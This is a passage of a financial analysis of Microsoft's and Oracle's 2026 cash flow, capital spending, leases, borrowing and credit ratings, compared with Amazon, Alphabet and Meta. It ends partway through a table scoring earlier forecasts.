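| Microsoft, $ billion | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 35.8 | 46.7 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Capex including finance leases | 37.5 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
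| Cash paid for property and equipment | 29.9 | 30.9 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Free cash flow | 5.9 | 15.8 | 19.6 | 18.6 |

Microsoft's free cash flow over the four quarters was about $60 billion. Fitzgerald counts $62.4 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together, so Microsoft produced nearly all of it. The combined surpluses at Alphabet and Meta only slightly exceeded Amazon's deficit.

In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft's free cash flow was $67 billion, close to the $66 billion in The Information's February estimates. Cash capex was about $13 billion higher than estimated, but operating cash flow was about $14 billion higher.

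### From $45.2 billion of capex to $39.4 billion of cash

The $45.2 billion of capex that Microsoft announced for the September quarter includes $7.4 billion of finance leases. Without the leases, capex was $37.8 billion. Microsoft paid $1.6 billion more than that in cash, probably for equipment that had arrived earlier.

A year earlier, by contrast, Microsoft took delivery of $23.8 billion of property and equipment, excluding finance leases, but paid only $19.4 billion. This change in payment timing accounts for $6 billion of the $20 billion rise in cash capex. Microsoft attributed the faster growth of cash capex than total capex to payment timing and a smaller share of finance leases, according to Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). So unpaid bills did not inflate Microsoft's September free cash flow, though they had inflated Amazon's and Alphabet's earlier in the year.

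Finance leases did help. If Microsoft had paid cash for everything in the $45.2 billion, its free cash flow would have been $12.8 billion.

### How much the late deliveries helped

In July, Microsoft had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the quarter. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said spending came in lower because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. She cut the capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $175 billion to about $170 billion for the same reason.

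Microsoft's free cash flow would have been positive even without late deliveries. It would have been $13.8 billion if Microsoft had spent the missing $4.8 billion in cash, and $8.0 billion if it had paid cash for a full $50 billion of capex, including finance leases.

They probably explain much less than $4.8 billion of it. Hood described the late capacity as leases of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and "GPU-as-a-service" contracts, under which a supplier runs the chips for Microsoft. A GPU lease can add billions to announced capex when it begins but take hardly any cash that quarter. The delay also cost Microsoft some revenue, because it still had more demand than it could serve.

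The June quarter is further evidence that Microsoft's cash flow doesn't depend on suppliers delivering late. The Star reports that free cash flow was $6.2 billion above analysts' average forecast, while capex was only $1.4 billion below what they had forecast.

Microsoft will find it harder to keep free cash flow positive in the December quarter. To reach $170 billion of capital spending for the year, it has to spend about $52 billion that quarter, when its operating cash flow is seasonally weak. If operating cash flow grows 29% again, it will be about $46 billion. With finance leases of $7.4 billion, cash capex would be about $44.5 billion and free cash flow would be less than $2 billion. A few large bills paid in December instead of January could make free cash flow negative.

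### Why the business brings in so much cash

Microsoft's operating cash flow was 63% of its revenue in the September quarter, compared with 51% at Meta and 33% at Alphabet. Its operating margin was 50%, while the highest Amazon has recorded is 13.9%. Much of Microsoft's revenue comes from software such as Office and Windows, which costs little to supply to each additional customer. Microsoft also spent less on property and equipment than Amazon or Alphabet did.

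Many Microsoft customers pay in advance. In the fiscal year to June 2025, the company added $187.0 billion to its unearned revenue, which is mostly money billed for services it has yet to provide, and recognized $179.9 billion as earned. The balance rose by $7.1 billion to $67.3 billion. Advance billing raises operating cash flow as long as sales keep growing. It also makes cash flow higher in some quarters than in others. Customers owed Microsoft $69.9 billion at the end of June 2025, and cash flow rises in the September quarter as they pay bills like these.

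Microsoft also generated cash in 2026 by getting more work out of its existing machines. Revenue at Azure, its cloud computing service, grew 48% in the September quarter, beating Hood's forecast of about 45% even though some capacity arrived late. She credited engineers who had freed up GPUs and found underused ordinary processors that Microsoft could rent out. This added revenue needs almost no capex. But Hood also said such improvements were hard to predict, and her forecast of 49% to 50% growth in the December quarter depends on finding more of them.

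### Renting capacity from other companies

When Microsoft rents a data center or chips, another company pays to build or buy them. Microsoft pays that company over the life of the contract, and the type of contract determines where the payments appear in Microsoft's cash flow statement.

Suppose a lease costs $1 billion a year and $400 million of the first payment is interest. If it is a finance lease, only the interest reduces operating cash flow, so free cash flow falls by $400 million. If it is an operating lease, free cash flow falls by the full $1 billion. A service contract has the same effect, because its fees are running costs.

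In July, Microsoft lengthened the useful lives it assigns to its buildings, which means more of its future leases will be classed as operating leases. The change took about $15 billion out of its 2026 capex forecast of roughly $190 billion, BTW Media reports. It will also reduce free cash flow in later years. Hood said in July that higher operating lease payments were already holding back operating cash flow.

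Microsoft will owe far more rent as leases it has already signed begin. As of June 2025, it had signed $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. A year later, the figure was $329.1 billion. Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be about $22 billion a year, more than a third of Microsoft's free cash flow over the last four quarters. The payments could be larger at first if many of the leases are for chips, which wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings. Microsoft will also earn revenue from the capacity, so its free cash flow may fall by less than the rent.

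Renting makes Microsoft dependent on how quickly other companies can build. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud suppliers. One such supplier, IREN, had just moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027. Microsoft expects its delayed capacity to arrive between January and June 2027, when it also plans to buy more chips.

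About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly chips, compared with half of it a year earlier. In July, Hood argued that this protects the company because Microsoft can slow its chip orders quickly if demand weakens. That is true of orders it has not yet placed, but chips also need replacing sooner than buildings, so Microsoft can't cut this spending for long without letting its capacity shrink or become outdated.

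### Payouts, reserves and borrowing

Microsoft kept buying back shares after Alphabet and Meta had stopped. It spent $17.7 billion on buybacks in the nine months to March 2026, up from $13.9 billion a year earlier, and $19.7 billion on dividends, up 10%. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the September quarter, slightly less than the $10.7 billion reported for that quarter in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY 26 Q1* (2025).

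The drop came from lower buybacks. Microsoft paid $6.8 billion in dividends in the March quarter. If it paid the same in the September quarter, buybacks were about $3.4 billion, down from about $4.5 billion a year earlier. The cash flow statement usually shows a higher figure for buybacks, probably because it includes shares that Microsoft withholds to cover employees' taxes.

Microsoft's free cash flow in the September quarter exceeded its payouts to shareholders by $8.4 billion. It probably won't cover them in the December quarter, and Microsoft would then have to use its reserves, raise money or buy back fewer shares.

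Microsoft's cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion in June 2025 to $78.3 billion in March 2026, even though its free cash flow over those nine months exceeded dividends and buybacks by $10 billion. Microsoft must have used more than $20 billion for other things, most likely acquisitions and stakes in other companies.

Hood told analysts in October that Microsoft had not yet raised money in the debt markets, although she called leasing "a form of financing" that it was already using. By then Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds. Hood also said Microsoft would seek additional funding when the terms were attractive. She had not said this in her prepared remarks in July, so Microsoft may be preparing to borrow before it runs short of cash.

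### OpenAI's part in the $677 billion backlog

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release gives a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. Microsoft expects to record about 30% of it, or roughly $200 billion, as revenue within twelve months.

OpenAI accounts for a large part of Microsoft's backlog. The backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, from $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Other customers therefore account for at most $460 billion of the June 2026 total, which assumes that none of the $368 billion was OpenAI's. That leaves at least $218 billion, about a third, for OpenAI. The true figure is probably higher, since OpenAI's share was 45% of $625 billion at the end of 2025.

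The 73% growth is also a poor measure of recent sales. The backlog was $1 billion smaller in September than in June, despite a large new Azure contract. If it stays at $677 billion in December, its yearly growth will drop to about 8%, because the year-earlier figure will then include the big OpenAI contracts too.

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the September quarter, about 11% of the company's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). In the fiscal year to June, it had brought in $24.1 billion, or 7%. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. That equals three months of its average payments for the year, so OpenAI does not seem to pay in advance as many software customers do.

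If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could lose up to $10 billion of cash a quarter, more than half of its latest free cash flow. Microsoft could rent OpenAI's capacity to other customers, but only while demand exceeds supply.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says he wants a broad range of business customers. He told analysts in October that relying on four customers who buy a lot of capacity is "not a business as far as I'm concerned." Microsoft's customer base is already broader than its backlog suggests. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in the last fiscal year came from customers other than developers of the most advanced AI models, though OpenAI's share of revenue has been rising.

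### Will Microsoft stay positive in 2027?

Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in fiscal 2027, and BNP Paribas's analysts said in February that it was the company likely to hold up best. However, S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the six companies it covers, including Microsoft, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

Part of the disagreement may come from reading a forecast for the group as a forecast for each company. Microsoft had $54 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. Even if every finance lease counted as capex, it would have had $42 billion, and nothing in its fourth-quarter plans could use that up. S&P makes other adjustments, but they would have to be enormous to turn Microsoft's 2026 figure negative. A combined deficit is much more plausible, because Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and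 Microsoft together had a surplus of only about $2 billion in those nine months, before adding Oracle and SpaceX.

Microsoft's forecast also covers a different period, since its fiscal 2027 ends in June and includes only half of calendar 2027. The forecast looks fairly safe. If operating cash flow grows 20% for the fiscal year, Microsoft's cash capital spending could reach about $68 billion in each of the last two quarters, over 70% more than in the September quarter, before free cash flow for the year turned negative.

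Microsoft's free cash flow in calendar 2027 depends mostly on how fast its capex grows. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend $1 trillion, up 37% from the midpoint of their 2026 forecasts. Yicai cites an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion, which would be a 78% increase from the same base if it covers the same companies. The table applies those growth rates to Microsoft's $170 billion of capex and assumes $30 billion of finance leases, about four times the September figure.

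| Microsoft's free cash flow in calendar 2027, $ billion | Operating cash flow grows 20% | Operating cash flow grows 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Capex grows 37% | 45 | 63 |
| Capex grows 78% | −25 | −7 |

Counting finance leases as capex would lower every figure by $30 billion but would not turn any surplus into a deficit. On these assumptions, Microsoft's free cash flow stays positive in 2027 unless its capex grows by well over 50%.

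## Oracle: heavy borrowing, a downgrade and the limits set by credit ratings

Oracle's operations bring in far less cash than those of the other four companies. For the fiscal year to May 2026, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion, about what Meta produces in one quarter. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex, or 83% of its revenue, which left free cash flow of −$23.7 billion.

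The table uses the results that Oracle (2026) published in September.

| Oracle, $ billion | Jun–Aug 2025 | Sep–Nov 2025 | Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Mar–May 2026 | Jun–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 8.1 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Part of it from AI customers' prepayments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Capex | 8.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 16.5 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −10.0 | −11.5 | −1.9 | −5.4 |

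The last two quarters look better mainly because some AI customers have begun paying in advance for the chips Oracle installs for them. Without these prepayments, the deficit in the August quarter would have been $16.8 billion. The prepayments reduce Oracle's need to borrow, but it still has to supply the computing, and it will receive no new cash when it records that revenue.

Oracle expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, which runs from June 2026 to May 2027. That is at least as much as the $90 billion of revenue it forecast in June. Customers will repay up to $25 billion of the spending, according to Babu and Nellis of Reuters. Even after counting these prepayments, S&P Global Ratings forecasts a free operating cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion for the year, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Oracle's deficit was $5.4 billion in the first quarter,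 so the other three would have to average about $12 billion each to match the forecast.

### Raising $88 billion in eighteen months

Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026. In June it said it would need about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027, half of it from an at-the-market share program like Alphabet's. It sold those shares by the end of August. It also said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, but it issued more in November.

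Ehsan (2026) reports in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* that on October 28 Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new financing through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. Refinancing old debt doesn't count towards the limit. Oracle's shares rose 11% that day to $144.54. Five days later, Oracle priced the whole $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

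Oracle raised $10 billion by selling 86.2 million shares at $116, 11% below the previous close and 20% below the price on the day of the promise. The sale diluted existing shareholders by nearly 3%, while Alphabet had raised $30.5 billion in June by selling a 0.7% stake. Oracle's new bonds pay between 7.0% and 8.65%, or 7.8% on average. Alphabet paid 4.8% on the dollar bonds it sold in February, a rate that would save Oracle about $300 million a year on $10 billion of debt.

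Oracle can still pay its interest comfortably. Its operating income was 4.7 times its interest expense in the August quarter, though Amazon's ratio was about 21 in the June quarter.

On November 20, Oracle called itself "the first hyperscaler fully funded for this investment cycle". Its finances roughly support the claim. Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August and raised another $20 billion in November. If Oracle runs the remaining $37 billion or so of the deficit S&P expects and pays about $5 billion in dividends, it will have about $15 billion left in May 2027. That money has to cover the first half of fiscal 2028, because Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half. Oracle also has financing from its vendors, but it must refinance its maturing debt and open its data centers on time. In July, S&P expected Oracle to raise more capital over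 the next two to three years.

Oracle also forecasts more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, over $70 billion above S&P's figure for fiscal 2027. Its $664 billion backlog of signed contracts makes this conceivable. Oracle expects to turn about half of the backlog into revenue within three years. That would average about $110 billion a year, more than its total expected revenue for fiscal 2027.

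### Why S&P lowered the rating

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and anything below it is called high-yield, or junk. S&P said that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business". In July 2025 it had expected Oracle to spend nearly $27 billion on capex in fiscal 2026, less than half of what Oracle actually spent. Its earlier forecast for fiscal 2027 was $60 billion of capex and a $24 billion deficit. S&P attributes most of the increase in capex to higher component prices and new contracts.

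S&P was also worried about Oracle's reliance on OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog and depends on raising money from investors to meet its commitments. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle might be unable to end its leases on the data centers meant for OpenAI, or might have to rent them to others for less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity for their own services, as The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* notes, but Oracle has less work of its own to run on it.

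Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle's data center leases will outlast its current customer contracts. Oracle has signed about $260 billion of leases that have yet to begin. Such leases run for 15 to 19 years, while Oracle's customers sign for up to five, according to Ranganathan in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. If Oracle pays the $260 billion evenly over 17 years, about $180 billion will fall due after a five-year customer contract has ended. Oracle may well find new customers for those years, but nobody can know yet what they will pay.

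### How a rating limits borrowing

To judge how much a company can safely owe, rating agencies compare its debt with its EBITDA, its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization:

leverage = debt and similar commitments ÷ EBITDA

Each rating comes with a threshold, which differs between companies. S&P has said it could downgrade Oracle again if leverage stays above 4.5.

At the end of May, Oracle reported debt of $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which puts EBITDA at about $30 billion. With a threshold of 4.5:

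most debt allowed = 4.5 × $30 billion = $135 billion

That would let Oracle borrow another $5.5 billion. If it borrowed $10 billion, leverage would rise to 4.65. If the equipment it bought with the money then added $2 billion to yearly EBITDA, leverage would fall back to 4.36. But the debt counts immediately, while the extra earnings arrive only after the data center opens. This helps explain why Oracle was willing to sell common shares, which add no debt, at a steep discount.

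S&P adjusts both debt and earnings when it calculates leverage. Andrew Chang, its Oracle analyst, put leverage at 3.6 in May and expects it to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years. PPC Land reports that S&P adds the $260 billion of future leases to debt, but S&P can't yet be adding all of them at face value, because that would make leverage about 13 on Oracle's reported figures. It probably counts the leases as they begin, and at a discount because the rent is due over many years.

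At a leverage of 4.4, EBITDA only 2% below forecast would bring Oracle to the threshold. S&P's capex forecasts for Oracle have missed by far more than that. S&P would act only if leverage stayed above the threshold, so one bad quarter wouldn't be enough, but the margin is still very thin. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepts that agencies may give companies time to prove their business models, but thinks S&P has been too lenient with Oracle.

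The best reason for S&P to be patient is that Oracle's earnings are growing fast. Operating income before depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) rose from $6.0 billion in the August quarter of 2025 to $10.1 billion a year later. Four quarters at the new level would bring EBITDA to about $40 billion and raise the debt limit in the example to $180 billion, although new leases will use up some of that room.

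### What a cut to junk would force

A company whose credit rating falls from investment grade to junk is called a fallen angel. Many insurers and bond funds have rules against holding much junk debt, and funds that track an investment-grade index sell bonds that drop out of it. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds that qualify for such indexes, according to Wallstreetcn. If Oracle fell to junk, many holders would have to sell these bonds to investors in high-yield debt, a much smaller market, and would probably get poor prices.

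Another cut by S&P alone would probably not set off most of this selling. The main indexes combine the ratings of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and the other two rated Oracle one notch higher than S&P did in August. Moody's kept its Baa2 rating, equivalent to BBB, on November 2, though with a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). But Moody's had written in February that among the hyperscalers "none are as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle", and that leverage could temporarily approach 5. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

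A downgrade would raise Oracle's costs on financing it has already arranged as well as on new loans. Ranganathan reports that the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line depends on Oracle's credit rating, and that $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data center campus is also tied to that rating. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data center leases. Utilities also care about their customers' credit, because they may build power plants and lines for a customer that later fails. A few weeks before the July cut, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to Milwaukee NNS, a local news service.

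Bond investors already treat Oracle much like a junk-rated company. By early August its bonds yielded 7% to 8%, which is typical of debt rated below investment grade. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost 215 basis points, compared with about 80 for its peers. In late November, Scott (2026) reported in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle* that credit traders still viewed both Oracle and SpaceX this way. A formal downgrade might therefore raise Oracle's borrowing costs less than it would for a company whose bonds still traded at investment-grade yields. More of the additional harm would come from forced selling and the clauses in Oracle's contracts.

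### The limits for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon

Microsoft has S&P's highest rating, AAA, but it can carry much less debt relative to its earnings than Oracle can before risking a downgrade. Its rating comes under threat if its debt, leases and similar commitments exceed about one year's EBITDA. S&P allows little debt at AAA because the rating has to hold up through very bad years. If Microsoft lost its AAA, its debt would still be among the safest that any company issues.

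A limit of one times EBITDA allows Microsoft a very large sum, since its operating income was about $46 billion in the September quarter, or $184 billion a year, before adding back depreciation. But it had signed $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Even after a discount for later payments, those leases could bring Microsoft close to its limit if they all began at once. They will begin over several years, during which its earnings should grow, but they could still put pressure on its S&P rating even if it sold no bonds.

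Alphabet, rated AA+, has more room to borrow. It had no net debt in June, and S&P might downgrade it if its net debt reached $200 billion.

Wallstreetcn, citing S&P's September outlook, reports that Amazon's AA rating could come under pressure around 2027 if its earnings don't improve or its capex doesn't slow. Amazon plans to raise its capex that year, so relieving the pressure will depend on earnings. A cut from AA to A would raise its interest costs somewhat but would not force investment-grade funds to sell. Amazon can therefore accept a downgrade of a notch or two for the sake of its building program, while a one-notch cut by S&P would give Oracle a junk rating.

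### S&P's forecast of a recovery in 2029

S&P Global Ratings' August forecast, *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), projects combined capex above $1.3 trillion in 2027 for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, which also rents out AI computing. S&P expects all six companies to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. It generally assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue growth speeds up and capex grows more slowly.

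The forecast in S&P's release is for "all six hyperscalers", not just their combined total. It is hard to believe for Microsoft, which has run a surplus so far in 2026, but much more convincing for Oracle and Amazon.

S&P also expects the six to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and AI between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). They probably spent about $0.5 trillion in 2025 and will spend $0.8 trillion to $0.9 trillion in 2026. With $1.3 trillion in 2027, that leaves over $4 trillion for 2028 through 2030, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The recovery S&P expects would therefore require the companies to earn enough to support even higher spending.

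The five companies other than SpaceX had operating cash flow of about $720 billion over their latest four quarters. That would have to roughly double by 2029 to cover $1.4 trillion of capex, which requires growth of more than 20% a year. Amazon and Microsoft have recently grown faster than that, but Alphabet has not. S&P's forecast is therefore possible, though it leaves little room for a weak year.

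S&P can't check whether the new data centers will earn this much, because none of the six companies publishes its return on AI investment. This is surprising, since rating agencies often see confidential information. S&P suggests that the companies may find the returns hard to calculate or may prefer not to disclose them. It assumes that such large and successful companies probably know what they are doing and that the investments will pay off. Jassy's payback estimate for Amazon's servers is useful, but it leaves out the buildings, so it doesn't give a return on the whole plan.

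The assumption is reasonable for companies with long records of profitable investment, but it is a weaker basis for judging risk because all six are betting on the same demand. If that demand is lower than expected, their earnings will fall together, and S&P warns that their financial ties could spread the losses. A company that has lent to an AI developer, guaranteed a data center and signed the developer as a customer could lose money on all three.

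Moody's *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026) came out on the same day as S&P's August forecast and was more favorable. The two agencies differ mainly in emphasis. A strong advertising or software business can keep a company solvent through several years of negative free cash flow, so a company can run a large deficit and still merit a high rating. Oracle has the least protection of this kind, and Moody's negative outlook on its debt suggests that the favorable view applies least to it.

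### Debt that S&P cannot see

On October 19, Mark Habib, S&P's head of digital infrastructure, told reporters in London that it was safe to assume "there is more (debt) out there that we are not seeing" (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He was referring to arrangements in which hyperscalers in effect guarantee data centers or smaller AI companies, as Meta and Alphabet have done. If a company doesn't disclose such a guarantee and S&P doesn't rate the deal, S&P may never learn of it. Habib didn't estimate the total.

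He still saw no need to change any ratings. S&P takes a longer view in its ratings than investors do in market prices, and he did not think the recent fall in AI-related bonds showed a major mismatch between the two. He would reconsider if the spending no longer looked sustainable, for example because the companies raised it again or competition became too intense.

S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025 and took a year to cut its rating, while capex ran at twice the forecast. A rating that changed with every market swing would be of little use to a long-term lender, but Oracle's case shows how risky it can be to wait. Habib had said that further increases in investment could change S&P's view. Within weeks of his remarks, Alphabet and Amazon reported larger cash deficits, and Amazon announced its capex increase for 2027.

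Bond investors had become more cautious well before then. Alvarez (2026), in *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious*, summarizes S&P's meetings with investors up to June. The investors believed in the demand for AI computing but worried about overbuilding and about who would bear the loss if a specialized data center lost its tenant.

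The sharpest falls came at the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing. By mid-October their debt had fallen to increasingly stressed prices as investors worried about how much they had borrowed. Most of them have no software or advertising business to pay their lenders if AI revenue disappoints. Hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds, so they could be affected too. A neocloud that can't borrow at a rate it can afford may deliver its data centers late, or ask a larger customer to prepay or guarantee its debt. The hyperscaler would then have to choose between waiting for the capacity and taking on more of the risk it had avoided by renting.

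## The five companies compared: who paid for the gap and whether it can close

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent more on buildings and equipment (capex) than their operations generated in cash. A Reuters analysis published on October 30, based on the companies' results and data from LSEG, a financial data company, put their capex at $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. The shortfall was $14.0 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

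The five companies' combined operating cash flow grew 29% to a record, but their capital spending doubled. The cash flow figure includes $16.0 billion that Oracle's AI customers paid in advance. Without those prepayments, operating cash flow would have grown about 25%.

### Why other counts show a surplus

On the same day, Fitzgerald reported positive free cash flow of $62.4 billion. His count leaves out Oracle and covers twelve months instead of nine, so it includes October to December 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $60.5 billion of free cash flow in that quarter and less than $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

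Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE*, reports a third figure that falls between these two: the five companies' combined free cash flow dropped from $213 billion to $33 billion in three years. Oracle had a deficit of $28.8 billion over its latest four quarters, and subtracting that from Fitzgerald's total leaves $33.6 billion. Prior's $33 billion is therefore almost certainly the twelve-month figure with Oracle included.

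The nine-month count best shows the effect of the 2026 spending so far, though it leaves out the holiday quarter. The twelve-month counts include the holiday quarter, which came before the new spending plans.

### What each company chose

The table compares the five companies' choices. Oracle's free cash flow covers December 2025 to August 2026, the closest match to the others' nine months.

| $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Oracle |
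|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, nine months | −58 | −5 | 11 | 54 | −19 |
| Buybacks | none since 2022 | stopped | stopped | reduced | almost none |
| Dividends | never paid | raised 5% | kept | raised 10% | kept |
| Cash and securities | steady at 123 (June) | up to 242 (June) | up to 90 (June) | down to 78 (March) | 37 (August) |
| Debt raised | 115 by September | about 80 by September | 25 by June | 25 in October | 43 in fiscal 2026, 10 in November |
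| New stock sold | none | 62 by September | none | none | 20 by August, 10 in November |
| Leases not yet begun | 94 of leases already begun | 131 | 356 | 329 | 260 |

In its February analysis, the Financial Times named reserves as one of three places to find the money. The companies hardly used them. Alphabet and Meta held more cash and securities in June than at the start of the year, and Amazon held the same amount. Microsoft's reserves fell, although it had the largest surplus. The others preferred to borrow or sell stock while investors were willing, and to keep their reserves in case that changed.

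### Why buybacks went first

The five companies spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Their dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37.0 billion. Alphabet and Meta account for nearly all of the drop in buybacks, according to 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026), which retells the Reuters analysis. They bought back $66.5 billion of stock in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same period of 2026. Microsoft made almost all of the remaining purchases, but it was also cutting back. Its $3.4 billion of buybacks in the March quarter was the lowest total for the four biggest spenders in nearly a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Stock Buybacks Vanish as AI Spending Spree Eats Up Cash* (2026).

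Investors treat a dividend as a commitment, and cutting dividends would have saved much less than cutting buybacks. Alphabet and Meta paid about $12 billion in dividends over the nine months, less than a fifth of what they had spent on buybacks a year earlier. Microsoft, which pays more than half of the group's dividends, didn't need the money.

The five companies spent $50.6 billion on dividends and buybacks. This was 9.3% of their operating cash flow, down from 27.4% a year earlier and the lowest share in at least 15 years. Free cash flow covered most of these payouts. Microsoft paid about two thirds of the total and had enough free cash flow to cover it, and Meta's free cash flow also covered its dividends. Only Alphabet and Oracle had negative free cash flow while paying dividends, which came to about $12 billion between them. Reuters concluded from the group's negative free cash flow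 that the payouts in effect came from reserves, borrowing or share sales, which is true of the five combined but misleading for most of the money.

The group's free cash flow was $157.5 billion lower than a year earlier. Lower payouts to shareholders offset $65.1 billion of that drop, or about 41%, so the companies did not have to raise money to cover that part. After nine months of payouts, the five had $27.8 billion left in 2025 but were $64.6 billion short in 2026.

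### How much they raised from investors

Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, counts $182.0 billion of bonds sold by the five companies in US markets by October 30, up from $93.3 billion in all of 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024. Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, counted $228.8 billion by October 8, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). The five sold less than $50 billion in every year from 2018 to 2024. Tianfeng's figure is probably higher because it includes bonds sold abroad, such as Alphabet's in sterling, euros and yen.

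Adding Microsoft's sale in late October and Oracle's in November brings Tianfeng's total to about $264 billion, near the middle of the $228 billion to $296 billion range in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Microsoft was the last of the five companies to borrow. On October 29 it sold $25 billion of notes, its first US dollar bonds since 2017. The ten-year notes paid 5.55%, or 0.65 percentage points more than US government bonds. That premium was smaller than the 0.85 points Microsoft paid in 2017, despite a year of record bond sales. Oracle paid an average of 7.8% on the bonds it sold four days later.

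Alphabet and Oracle also raised about $82 billion by selling stock between June and September. Adding Tianfeng's bond total brings the outside money raised by early October to roughly $310 billion. The deficits at Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle came to $82 billion, and Alphabet and Oracle paid about $12 billion in dividends. The companies therefore raised more than three times what they needed to cover the deficits and dividends.

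Much of the rest went to things that free cash flow doesn't include. Amazon and Alphabet spent almost $96 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies in the first half of the year. Alphabet and Meta paid another $21 billion related to employees' stock awards. Some of the new debt replaced old debt, and Alphabet added about $35 billion to its reserves. Data centers were only one reason the companies raised money, but spending on them used up the cash that would otherwise have paid for these things.

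Bond investors are now much more exposed to the buildout. According to the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. That total includes many borrowers besides these five companies. According to Yicai, such borrowing made up about 31% of investment-grade bonds sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. EconoTimes adds that mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks could bear losses if the cycle reversed.

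Leases and supply contracts postpone part of the cost. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, and that these had grown faster than the companies' debt. More than $1 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun. Like KBRA's similar total, the $3 trillion isn't comparable with debt, but the leases and contracts will require cash in later years, when the companies hope their free cash flow will have recovered.

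### How the February forecasts have held up

Full-year results for 2026 will not come out until early 2027, so any score is provisional. The right-hand column shows where each company is heading if it keeps to its spending plan and its operating cash flow grows at the rates used in the earlier sections.

| $ billion | February forecast | Result or current course |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four largest, 2026 | about 650 | 720 to 740 |
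| Amazon's free cash flow, 2026 | −17 to −28 | about −40 |
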